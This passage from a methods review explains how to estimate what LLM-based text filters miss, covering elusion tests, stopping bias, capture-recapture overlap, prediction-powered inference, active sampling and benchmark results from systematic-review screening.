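The false omission rate depends partly on how common relevant items are. A filter that discards half of the relevant items in a collection where 1% of items are relevant has a lower false omission rate than one that discards 5% of them in a collection where 20% are relevant. A fixed target such as "below 1%" is therefore strict for some collections and almost meaningless for others.

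### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers call a discard audit an elusion test. According to ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, the test is supplementing or even replacing direct estimates of recall, partly because its results are easier to interpret and it can require less reading. The saving can be large. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) calculate that estimating recall to within 5 percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, people would have to read 38,500 to find that many.

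An elusion sample is much smaller. A popular size was 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate any proportion to within 2 percentage points, and proportions near 1% to within about 0.4 points. But when the prevalence is 1%, elusion ranges only from 0% for a perfect filter to about 1% for a useless one, so a margin of 0.4 points is large relative to that range.

One strict version, accept on zero, passes a review only if the sample contains no relevant documents. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm (2017) calculates that guarding against recall below 70% requires a sample of about 12 divided by the prevalence, or 240 documents at a prevalence of 5%. However, the test also rejects most good reviews. By his formula, a review with 90% recall would pass only 29% of the time, and a pass is more likely than a failure only when recall exceeds 94%.

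Dimm also objects that the checkers know the software has rejected everything they are shown. After seeing one irrelevant document after another, they may become less willing to call a borderline one relevant, and under accept on zero a single such decision can turn a failure into a pass. He recommends sampling from the whole collection and keeping the checkers blind to the filter's decisions, so that any shift in their standards affects kept and rejected documents alike. This is generally less efficient, because some of the checks go to kept documents, which can't be misses. But the filter in the running example discards 91% of its items, so sampling the whole collection takes only about 10% more checks to reach the same limit on misses. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) instead proposes mixing blind assessments into the review itself.

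Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents can expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success, and that an estimate for the software alone leaves out losses at other stages. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, the software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers identify 75% of the ones that remain, the whole process finds only 42%. An elusion test, which samples the software's discards, would measure only the losses at the software stage.

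Both points apply to model filters. The objection to sample size is convincing for samples of a few hundred, which leave a range of 55% to 97% in the running example. A large enough sample does give a useful limit, so the objection is mostly about the effort of checking that many items. The objection about stages is easier to meet, because researchers can draw the sample from everything that any stage has removed, including items that a keyword search rejected before they reached the model.

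### Testing until the filter passes

When a review fails an elusion test, legal teams often use the checked documents to train the software further, continue the review and test again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) explain in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that the eventual pass is unreliable. Each new test may by chance draw a sample that makes the review look better than it is, and teams stop testing once they pass.

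They prove the bias with a simple case in which all N documents in a collection are relevant and the goal is to find half of them. Reviewers set aside a random sample of n documents beforehand and stop as soon as they have come across half of that sample. Their recall at that point averages

½ × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N

which is below one half whenever the sample is smaller than the collection. For a large collection and a sample of 10, it is about 45%. With a sample of 100, it is 49.5%, so the bias in this case is minor unless the sample is small.

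Repeating a pass-or-fail test until the filter passes can do more damage. Suppose researchers require 299 checks without a miss to show that the false omission rate is below 1%. The filter in the running example has a rate of 1.1%, so it should fail, and a single test would pass it only about 4% of the time. But if the researchers reword the prompt after each failure, without improving it, and check another 299 discards each time, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 30%. A paper that reported only the last test would claim 95% confidence without justification.

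Researchers can test more than once if they plan for it. The simplest way is to divide the accepted risk among the tests. With ten planned tests, each gets a risk of 0.5% instead of 5%, and the number of checks needed per test for a limit of 1% rises from 299 to 528. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that this division is unnecessary if the candidates are increasingly strict cutoffs on the same score. Researchers fix the target, start with the most lenient cutoff and move to stricter ones until one fails, then use the last that passed. They can choose a cutoff that is too strict only if the first such cutoff passes its test, so the risk does not add up across tests.

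Dimm's test accounts for repeated checks of a growing sample. To test for a recall of about 75%, people first draw documents at random until they have 25 relevant ones. They accept the review if it had found at least 24 of these and reject it if it had found 14 or fewer. Otherwise they extend the sample to 50, 100, 200 and finally 400 relevant documents, with new cutoffs for accepting or rejecting at each step. The cutoffs keep the overall risk of accepting a review with recall below 70% to 2.5%. If actual recall is 90%, the test requires about 50 relevant documents on average, compared with 400 for a single large sample.

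Lewis and colleagues fix the stopping point in advance. To show 80% recall with 95% confidence from a random sample of 50 relevant documents, reviewers must continue until they have found 45 of them. The naive rule of stopping at 80% of the sample would let them stop at 40.

### Why labels that improve a filter cannot certify it

The misses in an audit sample are the most useful examples for improving a filter, but using them can make the same sample overstate the new filter's recall. Suppose the team in the running example rewrites the prompt until the model keeps the 2 misses found among its 200 checked discards, then runs the new filter on the whole collection. In the worst case, the new prompt recovers only those 2 items, so true recall rises from 80% to 80.4%. But the old sample now contains 198 discards and no misses, so estimated recall rises from 81% to 100%. The lower limit on recall,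 at 95% confidence, rises from 58% to 75%, although nobody has checked any more items.

The formulas assume that the filter was fixed before anyone drew the sample, so that a missed item was as likely to enter the sample as any other discard. This no longer holds once the team rewrites the filter to remove the misses found in the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require researchers to fix the filter, or a list of candidate filters, before they look at the labels that will certify it. They note that even learning whether a filter passed can influence the next design. The same problem arises when a team uses an audit sample to choose the best of several prompts, unless the limits account for all the prompts compared.

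Researchers can still use the old labels to revise the prompt as often as they like, as long as they then draw a fresh sample for the final check. If a team can check 600 items, it probably makes sense to use about 200 to improve the filter and keep the rest for the final check, although the best split depends on how bad the first version is.

### Errors in the human labels

The calculations so far assume that the checkers are always right. If they overlook relevant items, the upper limit on the false omission rate is too low. If they are known to recognise at least 80% of the relevant items they see, dividing the limit by 0.8 corrects for this. For 2 misses in 200, the correction raises the limit from 3.6% to 4.5% and reduces the lowest plausible recall from 55% to 50%.

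Checkers can also make the opposite mistake and call irrelevant items relevant, which makes the limit on misses too cautious. The effect is large when relevant items are rare. Suppose checkers find every relevant item but also call 1% of the irrelevant ones relevant. In the running example, a sample of 200 discards would then contain about 4 apparent misses instead of 2, and estimated recall would fall from 80% to 68%. Checking each apparent miss again would correct most of these errors and take little time, because there are so few apparent misses, but it wouldn't recover real misses that the first checker overlooked.

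When checkers wrongly call retained items relevant, they overcount the relevant items the filter kept, which raises the estimate of its recall. The same mistake among discarded items lowers the estimate. To put a limit on the filter's recall, researchers therefore need to know how often checkers make this mistake, as well as a minimum for the checkers' own recall.

When the criterion is a matter of judgement, there may be no correct label to recover. Grossman and Cormack say that a legal expert who read a whole collection would score roughly 65% on both recall and precision if measured against a second expert's independent labels. That expert would fail a requirement of 95% recall. *CascadeFilter* (2026), which uses a random sample to set the cutoffs of a cheaper filter, therefore states its guarantee relative to the labeller it treats as correct. If that labeller disagrees with the truth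 on up to 3% of items, a guarantee of 95% accuracy against its labels becomes a guarantee of 92% against the truth.

### What assumptions can add when nobody has checked the discards

Readers of a published study often know how many items the filter kept and discarded but have no audit of the discards. They can still calculate recall under different assumptions about the false omission rate. In the running example, recall would be 90% if that rate were 0.5% and 69% if it were 2%. This range is only as reliable as the evidence for the assumed rates. The rate from a study with a similar filter is weak evidence if relevant items were more or less common there.

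An upper limit on prevalence can be more useful. If earlier research or a small random sample shows that at most 6% of the 10,000 items are relevant, there are at most 600 relevant items. The filter kept 400 of them, so its recall is at least 67%. The weakest assumption is that the filter does no worse than chance, meaning that it keeps at least as large a share of the relevant items as of all items. It kept 8.75% of all items, so its recall would be at least 8.75%. That limit is valid but too low to be of much use.

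When comparing two groups, it is often more informative to calculate how many missed items would erase the difference. In the earlier example of public comments, people confirmed 225 relevant comments in the first year and 175 in the second, out of 5,000 each year. The filter discarded about 4,600 comments in the second year. If those included 50 more relevant comments than the first year's discards did, there was no decline. The false omission rate would have to be only about 1.1 percentage points higher in the second year for this to happen.

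An audit would have to be large to rule out a difference in miss rates between the two years. If people checked 300 discarded items per year, they would find on average about 2 misses in the first year and 5 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A single sample drawn from both years together would not help, because it would estimate the average miss rate and not the difference between the years.

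### Estimating misses from the overlap of two filters

A different approach is to run two filters and see how much their results overlap. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to literature searches. If filter A finds a relevant items, filter B finds b, and both find c of them, the estimated number of relevant items is a × b / c. The estimated number that both miss is

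(a − c) × (b − c) / c

The formula relies on B's success rate being the same for the items A missed as for the items A found. Suppose two filters each keep 400 of the 500 relevant items in the running example, and their errors are independent. About 320 items will be kept by both, and each filter will keep 80 that the other misses. The formula gives 80 × 80 / 320 = 20 items missed by both, which is correct.

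Webster and Kemp use a refined version of the method for a review in which one author found 177 relevant papers and the other found 265, with 171 in common. Together they found 271, and an estimated 4 or so remained. The method is appealing because it gives this estimate without anyone having to check a sample of rejected papers.

But the method assumes that all relevant items are equally easy to find. Suppose 400 of the 500 relevant items are easy to find and 100 are hard, perhaps because they mention the topic only indirectly. Each filter keeps 95% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones, so its recall is still 80%.

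| | Easy items | Hard items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by both | 361 | 4 | 365 |
| Kept only by A | 19 | 16 | 35 |
| Kept only by B | 19 | 16 | 35 |
| Missed by both | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The formula now gives 35 × 35 / 365, or about 3 missed items, but the true number is 65. Researchers would believe that the two filters together had found 99% of the relevant items, when they had found 87%. Webster and Kemp's refined estimate is 3.6 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so the true number is far outside the stated uncertainty. The error occurs even though neither filter influences the other, because both are more likely to miss the same items.

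Different language models probably tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a separate test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings also correlated strongly. That task is closer to filtering, although the human ratings were subjective.

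How often two models make the same mistake depends on the pair. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models on a set of difficult science questions. Among the four pairs it illustrates, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2% to 47% of the cases where at least one was wrong. Some pairs may therefore be close to independent, but researchers would need labelled items to find out which, and they could use those labels to measure recall directly.

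The two GPT-5.4 runs by Figalová and colleagues provide a test of the overlap formula on real screening decisions. Both runs kept 247 of the 316 eligible records, and another 29 were kept by just one of the two. The formula would estimate that both runs missed at most one eligible record, but they missed 40. Two runs of one model are an extreme case because they shouldn't be expected to be independent, but researchers sometimes take agreement between runs as a sign that little is missing.

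Researchers can also use more than two filters. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related estimator to decide when reviewers can stop reading, and in its simulations a cautious version matched the recall of earlier methods with less reading. But adding filters doesn't solve the problem of items that all of them miss. Figalová and colleagues compared nine screening results, some from humans and some from models, but could not determine from them how many eligible records every original screening process had rejected, because nobody had verified the eligibility of those records.

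When two filters tend to miss the same items, the overlap estimate is too low, so it gives a minimum number of misses and a maximum recall. The estimate can show that a pair of filters is inadequate, but not that it is good enough. It should be better when the two methods fail for different reasons, as a model and a human reader might. In Figalová and colleagues' data, seven eligible records each appeared in only one of the nine results, and each time that result came from a human.

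## Theory: estimates that combine model judgements with human labels

Human labels on a sample can be used to correct the study's result, whether a count, an average or a comparison, as well as to limit the number of misses. Several methods do this, all by treating the model's judgements as guesses about every item and using the human labels to estimate how far off those guesses are.

### Every item needs a chance of being checked

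These methods all require researchers to know each item's probability of getting a human label, and that probability must be above zero. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) states this condition formally. If researchers draw 100 of 10,000 items at random, the probability is 1% for every item. They can also use a high probability for retained items and a low one for discarded items, as long as they set both themselves.

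If people read all the retained items in the running example but none of the discards, they get the earlier estimate of 4% instead of the true 5%, and they can't correct the error from their data. The 4% would look exact, because reading every retained item leaves no sampling error to report. Training a second model to predict the human labels wouldn't help, because its training data would contain no missed items.

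### Solving for prevalence

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, comes from medical screening. As explained earlier, the retained share equals (1 − specificity) + prevalence × J. Subtracting the first term and dividing by J gives

prevalence = (retained share + specificity − 1) / J

In the running example, this gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 5%, the correct value. But the result depends heavily on the specificity that researchers enter.

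| Recall used | Specificity used | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% (both correct) | 5.0% |
| 80% | 96% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 94% | 3.7% |
| 85% | 95% | 4.7% |
| 75% | 95% | 5.4% |

A one-point error in specificity distorts the estimate more than a five-point error in recall, because 95% of the items are irrelevant. If researchers assumed a specificity of 91% instead of 95%, the estimate would be negative.

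Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate. When the model has judged the whole collection, so that the retained share is known exactly, it is roughly

[(1 − prevalence)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + prevalence² × recall × (1 − recall) / m₁] / J²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of irrelevant and relevant items that people checked. The J² comes from the division by J. With a J of 0.2, one more percentage point of prevalence raises the retained share by only 0.2 points, so an error of 0.2 points in the numerator turns into an error of a whole point in the estimate. Errors grow by a factor of 1/J, which is 5 here, and the variance grows by 1/J², or 25.

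Even with a good filter, this correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. In the running example, if people check 500 random items and use them to estimate recall and specificity, the corrected prevalence has a standard error of about 1.34 percentage points. Ignoring the model and using the share of relevant items among the 500 gives a standard error of 0.95 points. Lee and colleagues work out the condition under which the model is worth using this way. If a filter's recall and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% even when half of all items are relevant. The same condition requires both to be about 96% when only 5% of items are relevant. None of the seven judge models they evaluated on a test of chatbot preferences met the condition, although one did on an easier test.

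### Adjusting the human sample

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human sample instead, and uses the model to correct for an unlucky draw. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that for a simple average it is the same as the difference estimator from survey statistics. The formula is

estimate = human mean on the sample + model mean on all items − model mean on the sample

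Suppose people label 500 random items and find 22 relevant ones, or 4.4%. The model flags 40 of the same 500, or 8%, but it flags 8.75% of the whole collection. The sample therefore contains a smaller share of flagged items than the collection does, and probably a smaller share of relevant ones. To correct for this, the estimate adds the difference between the model's two rates to the human rate, which gives 4.4 + (8.75 − 8), or 5.15%.

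The two model means are equal on average over all the samples that people might have drawn, so the adjustment adds no bias, however bad the model is. The means are comparable only if researchers fix the prompt before they look at the 500 human labels.

A bad model can still make the estimate noisier. The sampling error depends on how much the gap between the model's label and the human label varies from item to item. In the running example, the model makes 575 errors (475 false positives and 100 misses) and only 500 items are relevant, so the gap varies more than the human label itself. With 500 human labels, the standard error is 1.03 points, slightly larger than the 0.95 points from using those labels alone.

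Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fix this in *PPI++* by multiplying the adjustment by a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean on the sample + λ × (model mean on all items − model mean on the sample)

When λ is 0, the estimate does not use the model's labels, and when λ is 1, the method is the original one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, since the bracket is zero on average. Researchers can therefore choose the λ that minimises the estimate's variance. This λ equals the covariance between human and model labels divided by the variance of the model labels. Researchers normally estimate it from the sample, which introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

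For yes-or-no labels, the best λ is precision minus the false omission rate. If 18 of the 22 relevant items were among the 40 that the model flagged, precision is 45%, the false omission rate is 4 in 460, or 0.9%, and λ is 0.44. The estimate is then 4.4 + 0.44 × 0.75, or 4.7%. Multiplying the share of all items that the model flagged by precision, multiplying the unflagged share by the false omission rate, and adding the two gives the same answer. So in this simple case PPI++ is the same as the reweighting that medical researchers use to correct for verification bias. This method lowers the standard error in the running example to about 0.77 points, which is roughly what 750 labels would give without the model's judgements, instead of 500.

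The usual confidence intervals for these estimates rely on a normal approximation, which may be inaccurate when the sample contains only 4 misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also provide intervals that don't depend on large samples.

### A corrected label for each item

Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, applies the correction to individual items:

corrected label = model label + (sampled / sampling probability) × (human label − model label)

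Here "sampled" is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not. The table shows the corrected labels when people check a random 5% of items, so each error they find counts 20 times.

| Item | Model label | Human label | Corrected, if sampled | Corrected, if not sampled | Average over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, retained | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant, retained | 1 | 0 | −19 | 1 | 0 |
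| Relevant, discarded | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevant, discarded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average corrected label, in the last column, always matches the human label, even though individual corrected labels can be 20 or −19. A missed item has a 5% chance of counting as 20 and a 95% chance of counting as 0, which averages to 1. If its sampling probability were zero, it would always count as 0. When every item has the same chance of being checked, the average of the corrected labels is the prediction-powered estimate with λ = 1.

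The method also works for linear and logistic regressions, because they use the outcome only in sums of each item's outcome multiplied by its explanatory variables. If researchers replace each item's outcome with a value that is correct on average for that item, the sums will still be correct on average. This holds even if the model's errors depend on the explanatory variables, so the method also removes the bias from differential error.

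In the earlier example of 5,000 public comments a year, 5% are relevant in both years, but recall falls from 90% to 70%. The filter retains 9.25% of comments in the first year and 8.25% in the second. In a random sample from each year, the share that humans label relevant will be, on average, 4.25 percentage points lower than the model's share in the first year and 3.25 points lower in the second. Subtracting these gaps from the filter's figures gives 5% for both years.

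The correction is right on average, but it can be imprecise. With 500 labels a year, the 95% interval for the change would extend about 2.8 points either way. If people instead labelled all the retained comments and a random 500 discards, or 900 to 1,000 comments a year in total, the interval would extend about 1.1 points either way. Spreading the same number of labels evenly over all comments would give about 1.9 points. In many studies, people already read all the retained comments, so they would only need to add the random sample of discards.

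Egami and colleagues also let researchers train a second model that predicts the human label from the filter's output and other information about the item. To stop this model from learning an item's own label, they split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. Better predictions make the final estimate more precise, but even very inaccurate predictions don't bias the estimate in large samples, because researchers know each item's probability of being chosen for human labelling.

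Researchers often want an average over only the relevant items, such as the mean effect in a set of studies, and the same weights work for this. In the earlier example, a filter kept 80 relevant studies with an average effect of 0.40 and lost 20 with an average of 0.15. If people check a random quarter of the discards, they will find about 5 of the lost studies, and each gets a weight of 4. The weighted average is (80 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.35, the true value.

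None of this recovers the other 15 lost studies. Egami and colleagues say their method is unsuitable when researchers need a classification of each document. Researchers writing a literature review that has to discuss every relevant study can use the labels to report how many they probably missed, but they still have to find those studies. The method covers text used as the outcome of a regression, but not as an explanatory variable. As with any method of this kind, errors in the human labels carry over into its estimates.

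In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) found that the choice of model and prompt could change the sign of an uncorrected estimate. They point out that correction also helps economists because every prompt then gives an estimate of the same quantity, what people would have found by reading everything. A worse prompt only makes the estimate less precise. Researchers could still try twenty prompts and report the corrected estimate they like best, but those estimates would differ only by chance error.

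### Choosing which items people label

So far the sampling probabilities have been the same for all items, or have depended only on the filter's decision. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes checking items more often when the model is more likely to be wrong. The best probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, and for yes-or-no labels the expected squared error is the chance of an error. An item with a 16% chance of error should therefore be four times as likely to get a human label as one with a 1% chance.

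In the running example, the model is wrong on 54% of the retained items and 1.1% of the discards. The rule makes a retained item about seven times as likely as a discard to get a label, so 500 labels would cover about 200 retained items and 300 discards. The standard error falls to about 0.67 points.

Such a sample over-represents the model's errors, so it needs the same inverse-probability weights as the sample of doubtful discards described earlier. In the example, each checked retained item stands for about 4 items and each checked discard for about 31. The formula for the corrected label already includes these weights because it divides by the sampling probability. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the weights to statistics computed over pairs or larger groups of items.

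Researchers don't know in advance how likely the model is to mislabel an item. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025) estimate this by asking the model for a label and then for the probability that the label is correct. As human labels come in, they train a predictor of the model's error from this stated confidence, update it after every 50 or 100 items, and use it to set the next sampling probabilities. They also choose λ to minimise the error of the final estimate, so that misleading confidence scores can't make it less accurate than an estimate from human labels alone. In their tests, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by more than a quarter.

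For filters, the danger is that the model confidently discards a relevant item. If that item had a 0.1% chance of being checked and is checked, it counts as 1,000 items, which raises estimated prevalence in a collection of 10,000 by 10 percentage points. If it isn't checked, the estimate is slightly too low, with no sign of the error. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) attributes the high variance of active sampling in one of its experiments to extreme probabilities like this, and develops a more cautious version of the method.

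This is a realistic worry, because the two GPT-5.4 runs by Figalová and colleagues both rejected the same 40 eligible records. A simple protection is to mix in some uniform sampling so that no item's chance of being checked falls to zero, as Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) do in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*. If half of a budget of 500 labels goes to a uniform draw from 10,000 items, every item has at least a 2.5% chance of being checked and no label has a weight above 40. This seems a sensible default for discard audits, because no one knows much beforehand about which discards are wrong.

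### What the methods assume, and whether error rates can be reused

When people label a random sample from the collection under study, all of these estimates are right, at least in large samples, and they differ mainly in precision. The assumptions matter more when researchers reuse labels from an earlier project. Lee and colleagues list what has to stay the same for each method. Suppose a team measures everything perfectly in the running example, then runs the same filter on a new collection where 10% of items are relevant. If recall and specificity are unchanged, the filter keeps 12.5% of the new collection.

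| Method | What must be the same in both collections | Estimate for the new collection (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old human labels alone | prevalence | 5% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | average gap between human and model labels | 8.75% |
| PPI++ with the best λ, or reweighting | precision and false omission rate | 6.7% |
| Rogan-Gladen | recall and specificity | 10% |

Only the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when prevalence changes, which is the main reason to accept its higher variance. It assumes, however, that recall and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that researchers use the same model and prompt on both datasets. This defence is weak for filters, because a new collection will often have a different mix of easy and hard items, which changes recall even with the same model.

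*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the assumption fails. Applying one set of error rates to two groups whose true error rates differ magnifies the resulting bias by a factor of 1/J. In the public comments example, a team that used the average recall of 80% for both years would have a J of 0.75. Its corrected figures would be 5.7% and 4.3%, a decline of 1.3 points, although the uncorrected retained shares differed by only 1 point and the true share had not changed. If relevant comments had actually risen from 5% to 5.5%, the team would still report a decline, from 5.7% to 4.8%. Fiedler found such a reversal in real data when comparing two models' answers to biology questions.

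He recommends measuring J separately in each group and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero rules out shared error rates, but one that includes zero doesn't establish that sharing them is safe, since a small sample will produce a wide interval whatever the true difference. The check also requires labels from every group, so it brings back much of the labelling that reuse was meant to avoid.

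*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses no human labels. It combines several imperfect measurements of each item, for instance from different models, and infers their error rates from how they agree and disagree. This requires the errors to be independent after accounting for the true label and for features of the text, such as how hard it is to classify. Allowing for difficulty makes the assumption much more plausible than in the overlap formula for two filters, which fails when some items are hard for both. But models can make the same errors for reasons unrelated to measurable difficulty, and Ludwig and colleagues expect correlated errors because models learn from overlapping data. Researchers would need human labels to check the independence assumption directly. A random sample of human labels requires no such assumption about the models, because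 its validity comes from how researchers drew it.

Nearly all of these methods assume that each item has one correct label. For judgements such as whether a remark is offensive, Mehrotra and colleagues instead estimate a separate average for each group of annotators, and collect more of the human labels from groups whose views the model predicts badly.

### How many labels a model can save

For a simple average, the possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that with yes-or-no labels and a uniform random sample, no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than

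n / (1 − ρ²)

however many items the model labels. PPI++ reaches this limit when the model has labelled far more items than people have. For a filter, ρ² equals J² × prevalence × (1 − prevalence), divided by retained share × (1 − retained share). The table shows how many ordinary human labels each label could be worth.

| Filter | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
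| Recall 80%, specificity 95% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Recall 95%, specificity 95% | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Recall 80%, specificity 99% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Recall 95%, specificity 99% | 8.7 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

When relevant items are rare, even a very good filter saves few human labels, and improving its specificity helps more than improving its recall. A filter's accuracy is a poor guide to how many labels it saves. If 1% of items are relevant and a filter keeps a random 1%, it agrees with people on 98% of items, and the share it keeps matches the true share on average. But it saves no human labels, because its judgements carry no information about which items are relevant.

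Dorner and colleagues studied judge models that grade the answers of other models. Their main result is that if the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the other model answers correctly, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels. Suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 88% of its answers correctly. The judge makes more mistakes than the model it is grading, so the answers it marks wrong are a poor guide to the model's real mistakes. This limits how much today's models can help evaluate better ones. In the experiments with yes-or-no grades, judges could more than double the value of the human labels only when strong judges graded a much weaker model.

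The same limit applies to filters, because swapping the two labels doesn't change the correlation. If most items are irrelevant and a filter is right no more often than a rule that discards everything, the filter can at best double the value of the labels. The filter in the running example is slightly less accurate than that rule, so the limit applies to it. At a prevalence of 1%, a filter must be more than 99% accurate to avoid this limit.

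The limit is looser when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades. A judge that makes a tenth as many could in principle reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 20. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no also helps, but Dorner and colleagues show that a similar twofold limit applies to prediction-powered estimates that use these probabilities.

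Sampling some items more often than others can also beat the limit, which assumes a uniform draw. In the running example, the active sampling rule makes 500 labels worth about 1,000, compared with 750 for PPI++ on a uniform sample. Part of that gain comes from dividing the items into retained and discarded and checking the two groups at different rates, which researchers can do without confidence scores. The limit based on ρ still holds within each group, where every item has the same chance of being checked.

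## Screening tests in which the right answers were largely known

Literature searches give the most direct measurements of what a model filter loses. Systematic reviewers try to find all the research on a question and list the papers that qualify. Other researchers can then have a model screen the titles and abstracts from the same search and count how many of the listed papers it discards. The right answers are only largely known, because a paper that the original reviewers overlooked counts as irrelevant, and a model that keeps it is scored as making an error.

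### Twenty-three medical reviews

For *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025), Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues repeated the searches behind all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews known for strict methods. The searches returned 119,695 records with abstracts, of which the original reviews had included 271. The team tested 2024 versions of six models, so the results describe that generation.

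The researchers first tested prompts on a balanced set of 800 records, which combined the 271 relevant records with 23 random irrelevant ones from each review. The prompts ranged from neutral wording to an "extreme" push towards inclusion. They then ran five of the models on the full collection, each with the prompt that had worked best for it. About a third of the records in the balanced set are relevant, compared with one in 440 in the full collection.

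| Model | Recall, balanced set | Recall, full set | Precision, balanced set | Precision, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 45.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.1% | 84.1% | 57.8% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.9% | 82.3% | 92.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.0% | 75.6% | 87.3% | 6.8% |

Precision fell sharply in the full set even though the models were no worse at recognising irrelevant records. Claude discarded 97% of them in the balanced set and 98% in the full one, but the 2% it kept out of 119,000 came to more than 2,000 papers. Someone who had seen only the balanced result would expect nine in ten of the kept records to be relevant, but in the full set only one in ten was.

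Recall barely changed, and Sanghera and colleagues take this as a sign that the models hold up under realistic conditions. It is weaker evidence than it looks because both sets contain the same 271 relevant records, which the team had already used to choose the prompts. The full run was therefore a new test of precision but not of recall.

The 48 papers that Claude wrongly discarded would also be very hard to notice in practice, because they were spread among about 117,000 discards, a false omission rate of 0.04%. About four in five random samples of 500 discards would contain none of them. GPT-3.5 wrongly discarded nothing, but only because its prompt made it keep 58% of all the papers.

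### Combining models

Sanghera and colleagues also paired the models. Keeping a record if either model selects it can only raise recall, and requiring both to select it usually raises precision. When either model was enough, GPT-4o and Claude together kept 93.7% of the relevant papers and still removed about 94% of all records. When both had to agree to keep a record, Gemini and Claude had the highest precision of any pair, 14.5%, but kept only 69% of the relevant papers.

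Four pairs of models had perfect recall on the full set. All four included GPT-3.5, which had perfect recall alone, so the second model only added more records to read.

The other pairs show how much the models' mistakes overlap. For each pair, the table compares the number of relevant papers both models missed with the number expected if their misses were unrelated. Both numbers are calculated from the published recall figures.

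| Pair | Missed by the first | Missed by the second | Missed by both, if unrelated | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 26 | 48 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 26 | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 26 | 43 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemini and Claude | 66 | 48 | 12 | 30 |
| Llama and Claude | 43 | 48 | 8 | 23 |
| Gemini and Llama | 66 | 43 | 10 | 23 |

In every pair, the two models missed the same papers two to four times as often as chance would produce, although four different companies made the models. This is probably partly because some of the 23 reviews were harder than others for every model. A team that used the formula from animal counts to estimate its losses from the overlap between GPT-4o and Claude would have concluded that the pair had missed about one paper, when it had actually missed 17.

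### Newer models can lose more

In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) tested whether the models of 2026 lose fewer papers than earlier models. The test, in October, used 15 models and a benchmark of 24 software engineering reviews. Nine models screened all 34,528 records, and all 15 screened a sample of 1,726, about a fifth of which were relevant. The table shows some of the sample results.

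| Model | Relevant papers lost | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 51% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 51% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 60% | 82% |
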